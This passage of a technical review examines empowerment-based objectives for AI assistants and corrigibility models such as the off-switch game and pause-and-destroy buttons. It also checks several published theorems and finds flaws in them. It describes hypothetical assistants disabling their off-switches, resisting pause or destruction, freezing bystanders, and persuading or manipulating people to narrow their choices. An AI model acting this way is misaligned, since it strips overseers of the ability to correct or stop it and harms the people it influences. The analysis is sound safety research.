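$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}+\text{interference}}\right).$$

With a signal of 15 and noise of 1, that is 2 bits. If someone else's actions add interference of 4, it drops to 1 bit.

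Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When each maximised its own empowerment and one had a much stronger motor, the stronger one tended to stand upright and hold the other down. When one pendulum instead acted to increase the other's empowerment, its partner could get upright even with a motor too weak to do so alone. In a flock of 100 where all the others acted to increase one leader's empowerment, the leader's empowerment rose and the others lost their freedom to choose a direction.

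### Bystanders in a gridworld

In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant empowers someone else. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walk towards their own goals in a small grid, and the assistant moves boxes that neither of them can move. Their rewards are independent, so the task doesn't set them against each other.

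Write $J_B(\pi)$ for the bystander's expected total empowerment, with a discount for later steps, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0,$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a reference assistant, which here acts at random.

In one hand-built layout, the user starts in a corner behind boxes. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which gives the user more room but blocks the bystander's way out of a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. The assistant disempowered the bystander under all four objectives that Yang and colleagues tried: an estimate of empowerment, the variance of end states, discrete choice and entropic choice. When they moved the goals in this layout, the empowerment-maximising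 assistant still disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway.

Yang and colleagues also generated 400 layouts by computer. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the rules of the environment. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped achieve it disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%. Inferring the user's goal therefore doesn't solve the problem, which comes from serving one person and ignoring everyone else.

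These rates provide little evidence of how often bystanders would lose empowerment in a home or a hospital. The program that generates layouts boxes the user in and keeps the bystander's route clear, which leaves a lot of room for the user's empowerment to rise and the bystander's to fall. Yang and colleagues also don't specify how large a drop in empowerment must be to count. If an assistant affected the bystander no differently from the reference, random variation alone would produce a drop in about half the layouts, so a rate near 50% is hard to interpret by itself.

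### Why freezing separated the two assistants

Both extremes, 27% and 96%, come from the environment where the assistant can also freeze the bystander for four steps. Two differences probably explain the gap.

First, a blocked route matters more to an assistant that has settled on one goal for the user than to one that maximises empowerment. People in the grid can't walk through each other, so the assistant with one goal loses a great deal if a bystander stands in the way. Its objective doesn't penalise freezing the bystander, so it has a reason to keep them still. For the assistant that maximises empowerment, a blocked route removes only one option among several, and a bystander on the far side of the grid doesn't affect where the user could be a few steps later.

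The second is the reference assistant, which sometimes freezes the bystander by chance. If it picks at random among 14 actions, one of which is the freeze, the bystander will be frozen about a quarter of the time. A trained assistant that rarely freezes anyone therefore has an advantage over the reference, which would lower the trained assistant's rate. Repeating the test with a reference assistant that never freezes the bystander would show how much of the 27% depends on this.

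An assistant whose only objective is the user's empowerment can still learn to freeze a bystander. In a hand-built layout with a bottleneck, one such assistant did so more and more often as training went on.

### How much Theorem 4.3 proves

Yang and colleagues also give a theorem about *local trade-off actions*. Compared with some alternative, such an action raises the user's empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $m$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference does, added up over time. Let $g$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. Theorem 4.3 states that

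$$D_B \ge m\,\delta_B - g,$$

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever $m\,\delta_B > g$. For example, if it closes a door three more times than the reference, each closure costs the bystander at least 0.5 bits, and its other actions give back at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall.

This theorem is proved, but its premises already contain almost all of its conclusion. It assumes that maximising the user's empowerment makes an assistant take harmful actions more often, which is what we would like to find out. The final step of the proof doesn't use the user's gain, $\delta_U$. Checking the limit $g$ would mean measuring everything else the assistant does to the bystander, which is about as hard as measuring $D_B$ directly. A corollary is more useful because it gives designers a specific kind of action to look for, one that closes a bottleneck and leaves the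 bystander with fewer reachable places.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 versions of the hallway layout where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose too, but the user's reward was significantly lower than with the original assistant.

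Yang and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should protect another person's power when doing so makes it less helpful to its user. A hospital might want a nurse's robot to keep a patient's doorway clear even if this sometimes slows the nurse down, but the nurse might stop using the robot as a result.

A sum also protects people only weakly. It rises if the user gains 4 bits of empowerment and the bystander loses 3, even if those 3 bits were all the bystander had. The assistant must also know what each bystander can do, which gets harder as the number of bystanders grows.

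One alternative is to give people unequal weights. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities while following rules about access to information. The paper leaves the general problem of how to set the weights to future work.

### A formula for a whole population

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective for any number of people, with no distinction between users and bystanders. If $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$, based on the goals they could reach, then the aggregate power of everyone at one moment is

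$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

Heitzig and Potham's formula sums a penalty for each person that shrinks as the person becomes more powerful, and ξ sets how strongly the assistant avoids inequality. At ξ = 2, the penalty is 1 for a person with 0 bits of power, 1/4 for a person with 1 bit and 1/16 for a person with 2 bits. Suppose an assistant can give two flatmates either 5 bits and 0 bits, or 2 bits each. The first option has the higher total, 5 bits against 4, but the second scores higher under the formula, 3 against about 0.

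Their Proposition 4 derives the formula from axioms. The main steps are:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| The total depends only on how many people have each level of power, rises with each person's power, and ignores people whose power is the same in both states under comparison | $F\left(\sum_h f(I_h)\right)$ for increasing functions $f$ and $F$ |
| Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | $f$ rises towards 0 and never passes it |
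| Discounting all capabilities equally never changes which state ranks higher | $f(x)$ is proportional to $-2^{-\xi x}$ |
| For one person, the power in two unrelated situations adds up | $F$ is a logarithm |

In Proposition 4, Heitzig and Potham also require either aversion to inequality, meaning that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, or a limit on how far one person's gain can offset another's loss. Neither is needed, because the second and third rows already imply aversion to inequality. If unlimited power for one more person adds nothing, each extra bit must eventually count for less, and only one formula with that property meets the third requirement.

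### One person's last bit

Corollary 4.1 concerns a person who falls from 1 bit of power to 0, which means losing their last choice between two options. It states that no gains to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for this, provided that

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

At ξ = 2, if one of four people with 1 bit each drops to 0 bits, no gain by the other three can make up for the loss. Before the change, each person's penalty is 1/4, so the penalties add up to 1. Afterwards, the penalty for the person with 0 bits is 1, and the other three still add something, so the sum is above 1 and aggregate power has fallen.

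With four others, however, an assistant would take the first person's last bit if that left each of the four with more than 2 bits, because the total penalty would then fall below its starting value of 1.25.

Heitzig and Potham link the corollary to the idea of minimal individual rights, but such a right would normally hold however many people stood to gain from violating it. To protect one person's last bit against gains to 8 billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the assistant would then attend almost entirely to the people with the least power. The protection also depends on how much power the others start with. At ξ = 2, if they already have 3 bits each, at least 49 of them must gain to outweigh the loss, but raising a single person from 0 bits to 2 is enough.

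In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1. With this setting, gains to one other person can't outweigh the loss of someone's last bit of power, but gains to two others can. Among people with many options, the setting allows fairly ordinary trades. Taking one option from someone can be offset by giving two to someone equally well off, or five to someone with twice as many options.

Even with a strong aversion to inequality, the assistant may divide a resource unequally. Suppose two patients need the same medicine and there is only one dose. The full dose would give either patient 3 bits, and half a dose would do nothing. Splitting the dose leaves both patients with 0 bits and a total penalty of 2. Giving all of it to one patient lowers the total to about 1.02, so the assistant would do that.

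### Power over time and under uncertainty

An assistant also has to weigh power now against power later, and safe plans against risky ones. Heitzig and Potham first add up a penalty $Z$ over the present and all later moments, with $k$ counting the steps ahead, and then combine all the ways events could turn out:

$$Z = \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_r^{k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[Z^{\rho}\right].$$

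The discount factor $\gamma_r$ sets how much the future counts, η sets how strongly the assistant avoids uneven power over time, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty.

Propositions 5 and 6 leave three possible forms for combining moments and three for combining outcomes. In each case, one form is a plain discounted sum or average, one favours unevenness, and one penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the penalty in both cases. For moments, one of their axioms requires that an extra final moment of unlimited power change nothing, and only the penalty satisfies that axiom. For outcomes, their axioms allow any of the three forms. The penalty on uneven outcomes can have a large effect. At ρ = 1, an even chance of 1 bit or unlimited power over time is worth no more than 2 bits for certain.

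The axioms imply that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the aggregate unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it. At ξ = 2, two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate power of 1, and adding a third person with 1 bit lowers it to 0.42. The formula would therefore score every birth as a loss, and it would score a death as a gain if the assistant stopped counting the dead. A fixed list of people avoids this problem, but someone has to decide whether to include future people.

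Extra time steps lower the score too. In a world with one person, where ξ, η and ρ all equal 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, $L$ is about −4 if the person has 2 bits of power in each of the next 100 steps. If the world immediately reaches a final state in which the person has 0 bits, $L$ is 0, so the assistant would choose that final state. The remedy is to treat a final state as lasting. Repeating it for 100 steps lowers its score to about −6, below that of the better future. Heitzig and Potham let a final state repeat forever in one of their examples, but their general formula counts it only once.

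The order in which power is combined across people and over time also matters. Suppose that on each of two days, one flatmate has 3 bits and the other has 0. Aggregate power is the same each day whether or not they swap places, so taking turns gets the same score as leaving one person powerless on both days. An alternative in Heitzig and Potham's appendix combines each person's power over their lifetime before combining people. With ξ = 2, η and ρ equal to 1 and no discounting, taking turns then scores −1.3 and never swapping scores −2.0. Heitzig and Potham preferred to combine people first, mostly for practical reasons. For instance, this order gives a score for the present moment that can serve as a reward in training.

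### Choices the mathematics leaves open

Given the axioms, the propositions determine the shape of the formula but not the values of ξ, η, ρ and $\gamma_r$. Several axioms are also moral positions. One is that only the distribution of power matters, so the assistant gives no priority to the person who bought it and may even take power from its user. At ξ = 2, it would choose two people having 2 bits each over one having 5 and the other 1, although the total is 2 bits lower. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution among the possible effects of their objective and say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable.

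They also suggest a way to keep a user. The assistant could serve one person by inferring their goals, but only through actions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right] \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

The right-hand side is the total penalty if aggregate power stayed at its current level forever. This would work better for the nurse's robot than an objective without a user. But it protects only the aggregate, so one patient could still lose power if others gained enough.

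Comparing people's power is also difficult, because individual power depends on how finely each person's list of goals is divided. If one tenant's list is more detailed than another's, that tenant looks more powerful, and the assistant will favour the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant maximising this kind of power can exploit the choice of goals. Their bounds and Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment each cover only one person, so neither shows how the measure works across several people.

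Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human when the formula covers very large populations. They also leave out a person's ability to change other people's power. If a manager's list of goals includes being able to dismiss an employee, that goal raises the manager's score like any other.

Aggregate power also depends only on individuals' power, so it can miss what people can achieve only as a group. If no worker can win a pay rise alone but a union could win one for all of them, breaking up the union may barely change anyone's individual power, because the formula averages over whatever goals the other workers might have. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure every group's power to reach shared goals. A workplace of 20 people has more than a million possible groups, so someone would have to decide which of them count.

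## Human control: confirmation, correction and shutdown

An assistant that protects people's power might also stay under their control, because control over the assistant is a kind of power. Heitzig and Potham expect this, and they hope their objective will produce corrigibility (people's ability to correct, pause or shut down the system) without anyone having to add it separately.

In a version of the hall, an assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment could have a reason either to install a stop button or to prevent its use. Suppose two of the four rooms are open to everyone, and the assistant unlocks the other two on request. If nobody can stop the assistant, the person can reach four outcomes and has 2 bits of empowerment. A stop button adds two outcomes, since the person can also end up in either open room with the assistant off. That raises their empowerment to $\log_2 6 \approx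 2.58$ bits, so an assistant that considers only the present would install the button. But once the person presses it, they can reach only two rooms and have 1 bit of empowerment, so an assistant that also counts later empowerment has a reason to prevent the press. Salge and Polani overlook this conflict when they conjecture that long-run human empowerment would produce both responsiveness and self-preservation.

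Heitzig and Potham analyse three small models that bear on the question.

### Asking before obeying

In Proposition 8, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, but names the wrong one with probability ε each time they speak. The assistant chooses how many times, $k$, the person must state the same choice before it acts. If the answers disagree, the process starts again. The person's capability for each goal is then

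$$C(k)=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right]},$$

where γ is the person's discount factor. The numerator covers the case where every answer is right, and the denominator accounts for restarts. With ε = 10%, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the results are:

| Statements required | Wrong action in the end | Capability | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
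| 1 | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The best choice is two statements, so the assistant asks for confirmation once. (Heitzig and Potham reported in 2025 that it would ask twice with these numbers.) The formula also gives sensible results at other error rates. The assistant obeys immediately if the person errs 1% of the time, and requires three statements at 30%. At 50% it also obeys immediately, because further answers would give it no information. An assistant that maximises channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since capacity doesn't account for human mistakes.

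The model assumes that a person's mistakes are independent of each other. Asking for confirmation therefore catches slips of the tongue, but someone who has misunderstood the situation will confirm the same wrong order.

More importantly for control, the model assumes obedience. The assistant commits to acting after $k$ consistent statements and can't refuse forever. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would obey eventually anyway, because otherwise the person could reach neither goal. That is true under the proposition's assumptions that the choice is between A and B and that the assistant ignores everything after the order. The argument doesn't cover an order such as "switch yourself off", where obeying reduces what the person can do later.

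### Binding promises

Proposition 9 concerns commitments. Suppose an assistant offers a person two unlabelled buttons, each of which opens a different room. The person has to guess, so they get the room they want half the time. If only the rooms count as goals, their individual power at ζ = 2 is −1 bit. It rises to 1 bit if the assistant labels the buttons and commits to following the labels. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

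The proposition assumes one perfectly rational person, who thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out. It also assumes that the assistant can commit to any policy that doesn't involve chance, and that the person's goals don't concern whether it does so. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant does best by committing to the policy that would have maximised human power if it had made no commitment.

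The proof shows only that announcing a policy is at least as good as following it silently, not that this policy is the best one to announce. Suppose the assistant can wire two labelled buttons in either of two ways. With straight wiring, each button opens the right door 90% of the time and otherwise jams. With crossed wiring, each button always opens the other door. The person expects straight wiring. If the assistant says nothing, straight wiring is better, because with crossed wiring the person would never get the right room. If the assistant can commit to a wiring and tell the person, crossed wiring is better, because the person then always gets the right room. The proposition is therefore false as stated, although the assistant still has a reason to make some commitment.

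Predictability helps people direct an assistant, and a binding promise to stop on command would be valuable, but the proposition doesn't require the chosen policy to include one. A binding commitment can also reduce human control, because a person who later finds fault with the policy can't change it.

### Pause and destroy

In Proposition 10, one person has $y$ bits of power while the assistant is running and only $x$ bits while it is paused or destroyed. The assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because pausing and destroying the assistant are among the person's possible goals. At each step, the assistant assigns probability $p$ to the person wanting it paused and probability $q$ to the person destroying it.

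Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most values the assistant will disable the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It will allow pausing unless $p$, $q$ or the difference $y-x$ is too large. In their example, the person has 100 bits with the assistant and 90 without, and the assistant's discount factor is 0.99. The assistant keeps the pause button working only if $p$ is below about 1/11.

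This figure appears to rest on an error. Their formula for long-term power assigns each moment a penalty of $2^{-\xi\eta I}$, where $I$ is the person's power in bits. The proof uses $I^{-\xi\eta}$ instead, which makes the loss of 10 bits look far smaller than it is. The corrected calculation is easy to follow with ξη = 1. Call the penalty at 100 bits 1. With a working pause button, the penalty is 1/2 while the assistant runs, because the person has 101 bits. It is 512 while the assistant is paused, because the person has 91. Enabling the button is worthwhile only if

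$$(1-0.99p)\cdot\tfrac12+0.99p\cdot 512<1,$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 1 in 1,000. The table gives the largest $p$ at which the assistant still allows pausing, for a person who has 100 bits with its help:

| Bits the assistant adds | Formula in the proof | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any |
| 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 5 | 19% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |

If the person never pauses the assistant, the largest acceptable $q$ for the destroy button also drops, in the worked case from about 1 in 1,200 per step to about 1 in 400,000.

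Either way, the assistant accepts a pause less readily as it becomes more useful and as people want to pause it more often. Safety requires the opposite, since people most need to be able to stop a powerful system that they often want to stop. If people lose skills by relying on the assistant, $x$ falls and the assistant accepts a pause even less readily.

The model also leaves out the main reason for an off-switch, which is that the assistant may be doing harm. Here $y$ is always larger than $x$, and the assistant knows both. Heitzig and Potham suggest elsewhere that the assistant could assume a small chance that it will break down, or become corrupted and work to reduce human power. They propose this mainly to discourage dependence and protect people from failures. This assumption might also give the assistant a reason to keep its off-switch working, but they don't analyse that case.

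### Behaviour without a model

Heitzig and Potham also list behaviours that they expect but do not derive. The assistant would protect its own existence and functionality, and it might gain power. Their example is an assistant that does research and shares all its findings with people, some of which only the assistant can understand. This increases human power, but by less than it increases the assistant's. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people don't lose power.

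If the assistant becomes able to override any attempt to stop it, human control is weakened even if people's options keep growing, because people stay in charge only as long as the assistant's objective favours letting them. The assistant also becomes less likely to accept a pause as the gap widens between what people can do with its help and what they can do without it.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the assistant may sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They say it isn't clear that such refusals are undesirable, because they happen only when they increase aggregate human power. But the assistant would act on its own estimate of that power, and if the estimate is wrong, a refusal stops people from correcting the error. The one experiment in their 2025 paper contained no pause button, so there is no experimental evidence yet that their objective leads to corrigibility.

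### Deferring because of uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an assistant a different reason to accept shutdown: the person may know something it doesn't. The assistant has a plan but is unsure of its value to the person, $U$. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

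Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is then worth, on average, 4. If the person knows the plan's value and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 8, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad. By Theorem 1, waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is rational, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

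But if the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8-12e$, so the assistant waits only if $e$ is below 1/3. If the assistant is 99% sure that the plan is good, it waits only if $e$ is below about 2%. An assistant that is completely certain defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

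Theorem 2 expresses the same trade-off for an assistant whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting, and $\pi'(U)$ is how fast the person's probability of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how well the person's decisions match what is good for them. The second term is the loss from overruling the assistant at random.

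Designers can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an assistant that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. The game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the only source of information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's message to the assistant and shows that the person has no incentive to lie. This removes one possible obstacle, but an assistant could still become so confident that it ignores the message.

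This argument doesn't carry over to a goal-agnostic assistant. In the off-switch game, pressing the switch is evidence that the plan was bad for the person. In Proposition 10, the assistant already knows how much power the person has with and without it, so it learns nothing it needs from a press. If it treated a press as evidence that its estimate of $y$ was too high, it would again have an incentive to listen, but it would still defer less as its confidence grew.

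### Making control the only goal

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, starts from control instead. In *0. CAST*, he proposes training an AI system with corrigibility as its only goal. He argues that any other goal would give the system reasons to resist correction, and that those reasons could gradually overwhelm its willingness to be corrected.

Harms also proposed a formal measure, in which a person has power to the extent that the world responds to their actions. It compares two averages:

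$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}[v(d)]-\mathbb{E}[v(d')].$$

In both cases, the outcome is rated by the person's values $v$. The person acts on $v$ in the first case and on some other randomly chosen values in the second. Everything else in the world responds to those other values in both cases, so only the effect of the person's action counts.

Harms illustrates this with a queen who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite food 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders and work out her favourite from her body language, she always gets pizza but her power is zero. Unlike individual power, the measure therefore distinguishes control from getting what one wants. Harms's measure of corrigibility is the increase in power that an AI system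 causes, multiplied by a factor that falls if the system changes people's values.

Harms later found a serious flaw in the formula. Because it subtracts the second average, a system can score well by making that average as low as possible. In the second average, the person's actions match the values that the rest of the world responds to. A powerful system could therefore obey whenever actions and values conflict, and make the world terrible by almost everyone's standards whenever they match, as they usually do in real life. Harms concluded that the formula should serve only as a cautionary tale, though he still favours the broader approach.

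Potham also wrote *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) with Harms. It is a research agenda and doesn't prove anything about the resulting systems. It proposes, for example, preference training that rewards deference, and adversarial training against attempts to make a model resist correction. It also proposes rewarding a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which it cites Harms's 2024 work, so that method needs a new formula. Even a successful version would carry risks, as *0. CAST* warns that corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse because it serves whoever controls it.

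### Ranking control above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks safety above an ordinary task and adopts five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The assistant must shut down when asked, must not prevent shutdown and must not cause its own shutdown. Any systems it creates must accept shutdown too. Otherwise, it should pursue its task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. From highest to lowest weight, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Theorem 1 covers one round of an off-switch game in which the person and the assistant may have different information. If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal assistant proposes its action and waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. This holds even if the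 person makes mistakes or the assistant is certain of its plan, an advantage over the original off-switch game.

The guarantee comes almost entirely from the definition of the deference score, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off. With enough weight on that score, waiting must score highest overall. This is a legitimate way to obtain control, but the control comes from the designer's choice of score and weight, and the theorem shows that nothing outweighs it. It also produces an assistant that asks before every action.

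The paper argues that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria in the environments it considers. Its proof assumes that the assistant can get more reward by tampering than it could genuinely earn, and that the reward function assigns positive values to some catastrophes. But the proposed assistant also maximises a single number, the weighted sum. It does better because the designer chose suitable scores and because tampering isn't possible in the one-round game.

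Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds and to scores that a system has learned with some error. It requires the safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score. The smallest margin can't exceed the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the assistant gives little weight to anything after its next action. For any γ that small, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds contains a factor above 400 million, so the bound is useful only if the error in the learned scores is tiny.

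The theorem's guarantee that people benefit is even weaker, because it holds only if the task's average value is at least its maximum possible value in a single round. Even when the two are equal, the permitted error is zero.

Proposition 2 in the paper shows that a corrigible assistant can still leave people worse off on average, and that an assistant that benefits them on average may not be corrigible. For example, an assistant that always waits for approval will do harm if the person approves bad plans, while one that disables its off switch may happen to carry out only good plans. The paper also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system will ever violate corrigibility, although it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

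Other papers add human control to an existing goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer that stops an agent from resisting authorised changes to its goals. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of simulated worlds that contain no hostile forces strong enough to break it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The system predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goals without losing any reward, then pursues that predicted reward one step at a time. Because the prediction already assumes that no change will happen, the system gains nothing by preventing one. The method produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, through prompts, in language models.

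### A separate requirement

Giving an AI the objective of empowering humans doesn't guarantee that they can control it. In Heitzig and Potham's models, under narrow assumptions, an assistant with this objective asks for confirmation, behaves predictably, and accepts a pause when it adds little or people rarely want to stop it. But the same objective leads a very useful assistant to disable its off-switch. Giving more weight to human power doesn't prevent this, because the assistant disables the switch to protect that power.

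Designers who want people to keep control therefore have to require it separately, for instance by forbidding the assistant to disable the pause button whatever it calculates. The rest of the objective would still count every pause as a loss. The assistant could obey the rule and reduce that loss by persuading people not to press the button, so the requirement would also have to cover its influence on their decisions.

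## Manipulation, dependence and a person's own judgement

If an AI persuades people not to press a pause button, they still have all the same options. A measure of what people can bring about can therefore fail to reflect whether a choice is their own.

### Four open doors and a persuaded person

Suppose all four doors in the hall are open and the person used to visit each room equally often. Over several weeks, the assistant persuades them to want only the kitchen, and from then on they always take door one. Compare them with someone who starts going only to the kitchen because they have taken up cooking. The figures below count only the rooms as goals and assume no discounting and no mistakes:

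| Measure (bits) | Before | After persuasion | After taking up cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective empowerment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual power | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only effective empowerment changes, and it falls by the same amount for the cook as for the person who is persuaded. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would therefore have as much reason to discourage the cooking as to avoid the persuasion.

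Individual power stays the same when the assistant persuades a person to adopt a different goal, because it adds up the person's capability for every goal on the list, whichever one they have. It can fall if the assistant misleads the person about how to reach a goal. For example, if the assistant falsely claims that the study door is jammed, a person who wanted the study wouldn't try it, and their individual power would drop to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits.

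Goal revelation, the information an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens, has the same gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the probabilities of the goals are fixed before the interaction and don't depend on the assistant. The persuaded person always wants the kitchen and always gets there, compared with a chance rate of 25%, so their proposed monitor of success rates would show 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. But an observer who knows that this person always wants the kitchen learns nothing by watching them go there. The theorem behind the monitor still holds, but it assumes that all four goals are equally likely, which would be false in a population that an assistant had completely persuaded.

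A designer could try to measure the assistant's influence on the person separately, using Abel and colleagues' plasticity, but this measure counts teaching as well as manipulation. It also gives zero for an assistant that makes the same sales pitch every day, since a message that never varies carries no information. Asking the person to confirm a choice doesn't help, because someone who has been persuaded will confirm it.

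### Serving intentions that the AI can change

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems that do what people intend will gradually reduce people's control over their future, even if the systems are truthful, understand human values perfectly and don't seek power.

Mitelut and colleagues start from the premise that biology, society and AI systems all shape people's intentions. People can't reliably tell when something else has shaped an intention, because feeling in control of an action is different from being its cause. An AI system that looks for actions people will approve of can therefore succeed by changing what they approve of. Mitelut and colleagues expect it to do so, because making people simpler and more predictable is easier than solving their increasingly complex problems.

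The second premise has some support from psychology, but the evidence doesn't show how easily an AI system could exploit the weakness. Mitelut and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies that predicted simple choices with better than chance accuracy several seconds before people moved. They suggest that an AI system able to predict someone's actions with more than, say, 30% accuracy could be said to pre-empt their agency. By that standard, a person choosing among four rooms would lose their agency if they went to the kitchen 31% of the time, because an AI system could pass the threshold by always guessing the kitchen. Predictability may make manipulation easier, but a person can be predictable without being manipulated.

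In one of their simulations, Mitelut and colleagues model a person who chooses repeatedly among four actions. The actions have the same average reward, but the value of each drifts at random, and over 10,000 steps the person continues to use all four. They then add an AI system that recommends whichever action it rates most valuable. Each recommendation raises that action's value to the person by only 1/200 of the size of the random changes, yet the person ends up choosing a single action almost every time.

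Such a small nudge can determine the outcome because random changes mostly cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, they typically add up to about 100 times the size of one change. A steady nudge of 1/200 that size adds up to 50 times the size of one change, and it always favours the leading action. Letting the AI system see only the person's original values weakened the effect but didn't remove it. A hard limit on how far the system could shift any value preserved the variety, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

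The simulation shows that a weak but persistent influence can narrow what people choose. It doesn't show that an intent-aligned system would seek such influence, because the nudge is built into the simulation. All four actions remain available throughout, like the doors in the hall. The person receives more reward than they would without the AI system, because the action they now choose has become more valuable to them. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether it should be judged by their old values or their new ones. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

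The remedy that Mitelut and colleagues propose is to give agency its own term in the AI system's objective. Let $f(g_i)$ be the value of goal $i$ for the person's long-term wellbeing, including how achievable it is. After an action, the term is

$$K=\sum_i u_i\,f(g_i),$$

where the weight $u_i$ is 1 if the goal's value has not fallen. If it has fallen, the designer sets a different weight as a penalty. The formula has a flaw, because it multiplies the penalty weight by whatever value is left. Suppose a goal was worth 1 and the penalty weight is −10. If an action halves the goal's value, the goal contributes −5. If an action makes the goal impossible, the goal contributes −10 × 0 = 0, so the system would rather destroy a goal than damage it. Subtracting a penalty for the size of the fall would fix this.

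Even a corrected formula would not detect the persuasion in the hall if all four rooms remained achievable and equally good for the person. It also counts only goals that promote wellbeing, so it isn't goal-agnostic, and somebody has to decide which goals those are. Since calculating everyone's future agency would take a great deal of computation, Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking an AI system's actions against established rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

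A commenter on a summary post, also called *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, objects that people typically value having several good options. On this view, an AI system that learned human values would learn this one too, so agency should need no separate treatment. The reply in the thread is that other objectives would displace agency unless it had priority, and that human values are too flexible to protect it. A system could learn how much people value having a choice, as the commenter says, but if it can also change what people value, it could weaken that preference too. This possibility is a good reason to protect people's judgement separately, but it isn't evidence that every intent-aligned system will undermine it.

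### Useful false beliefs

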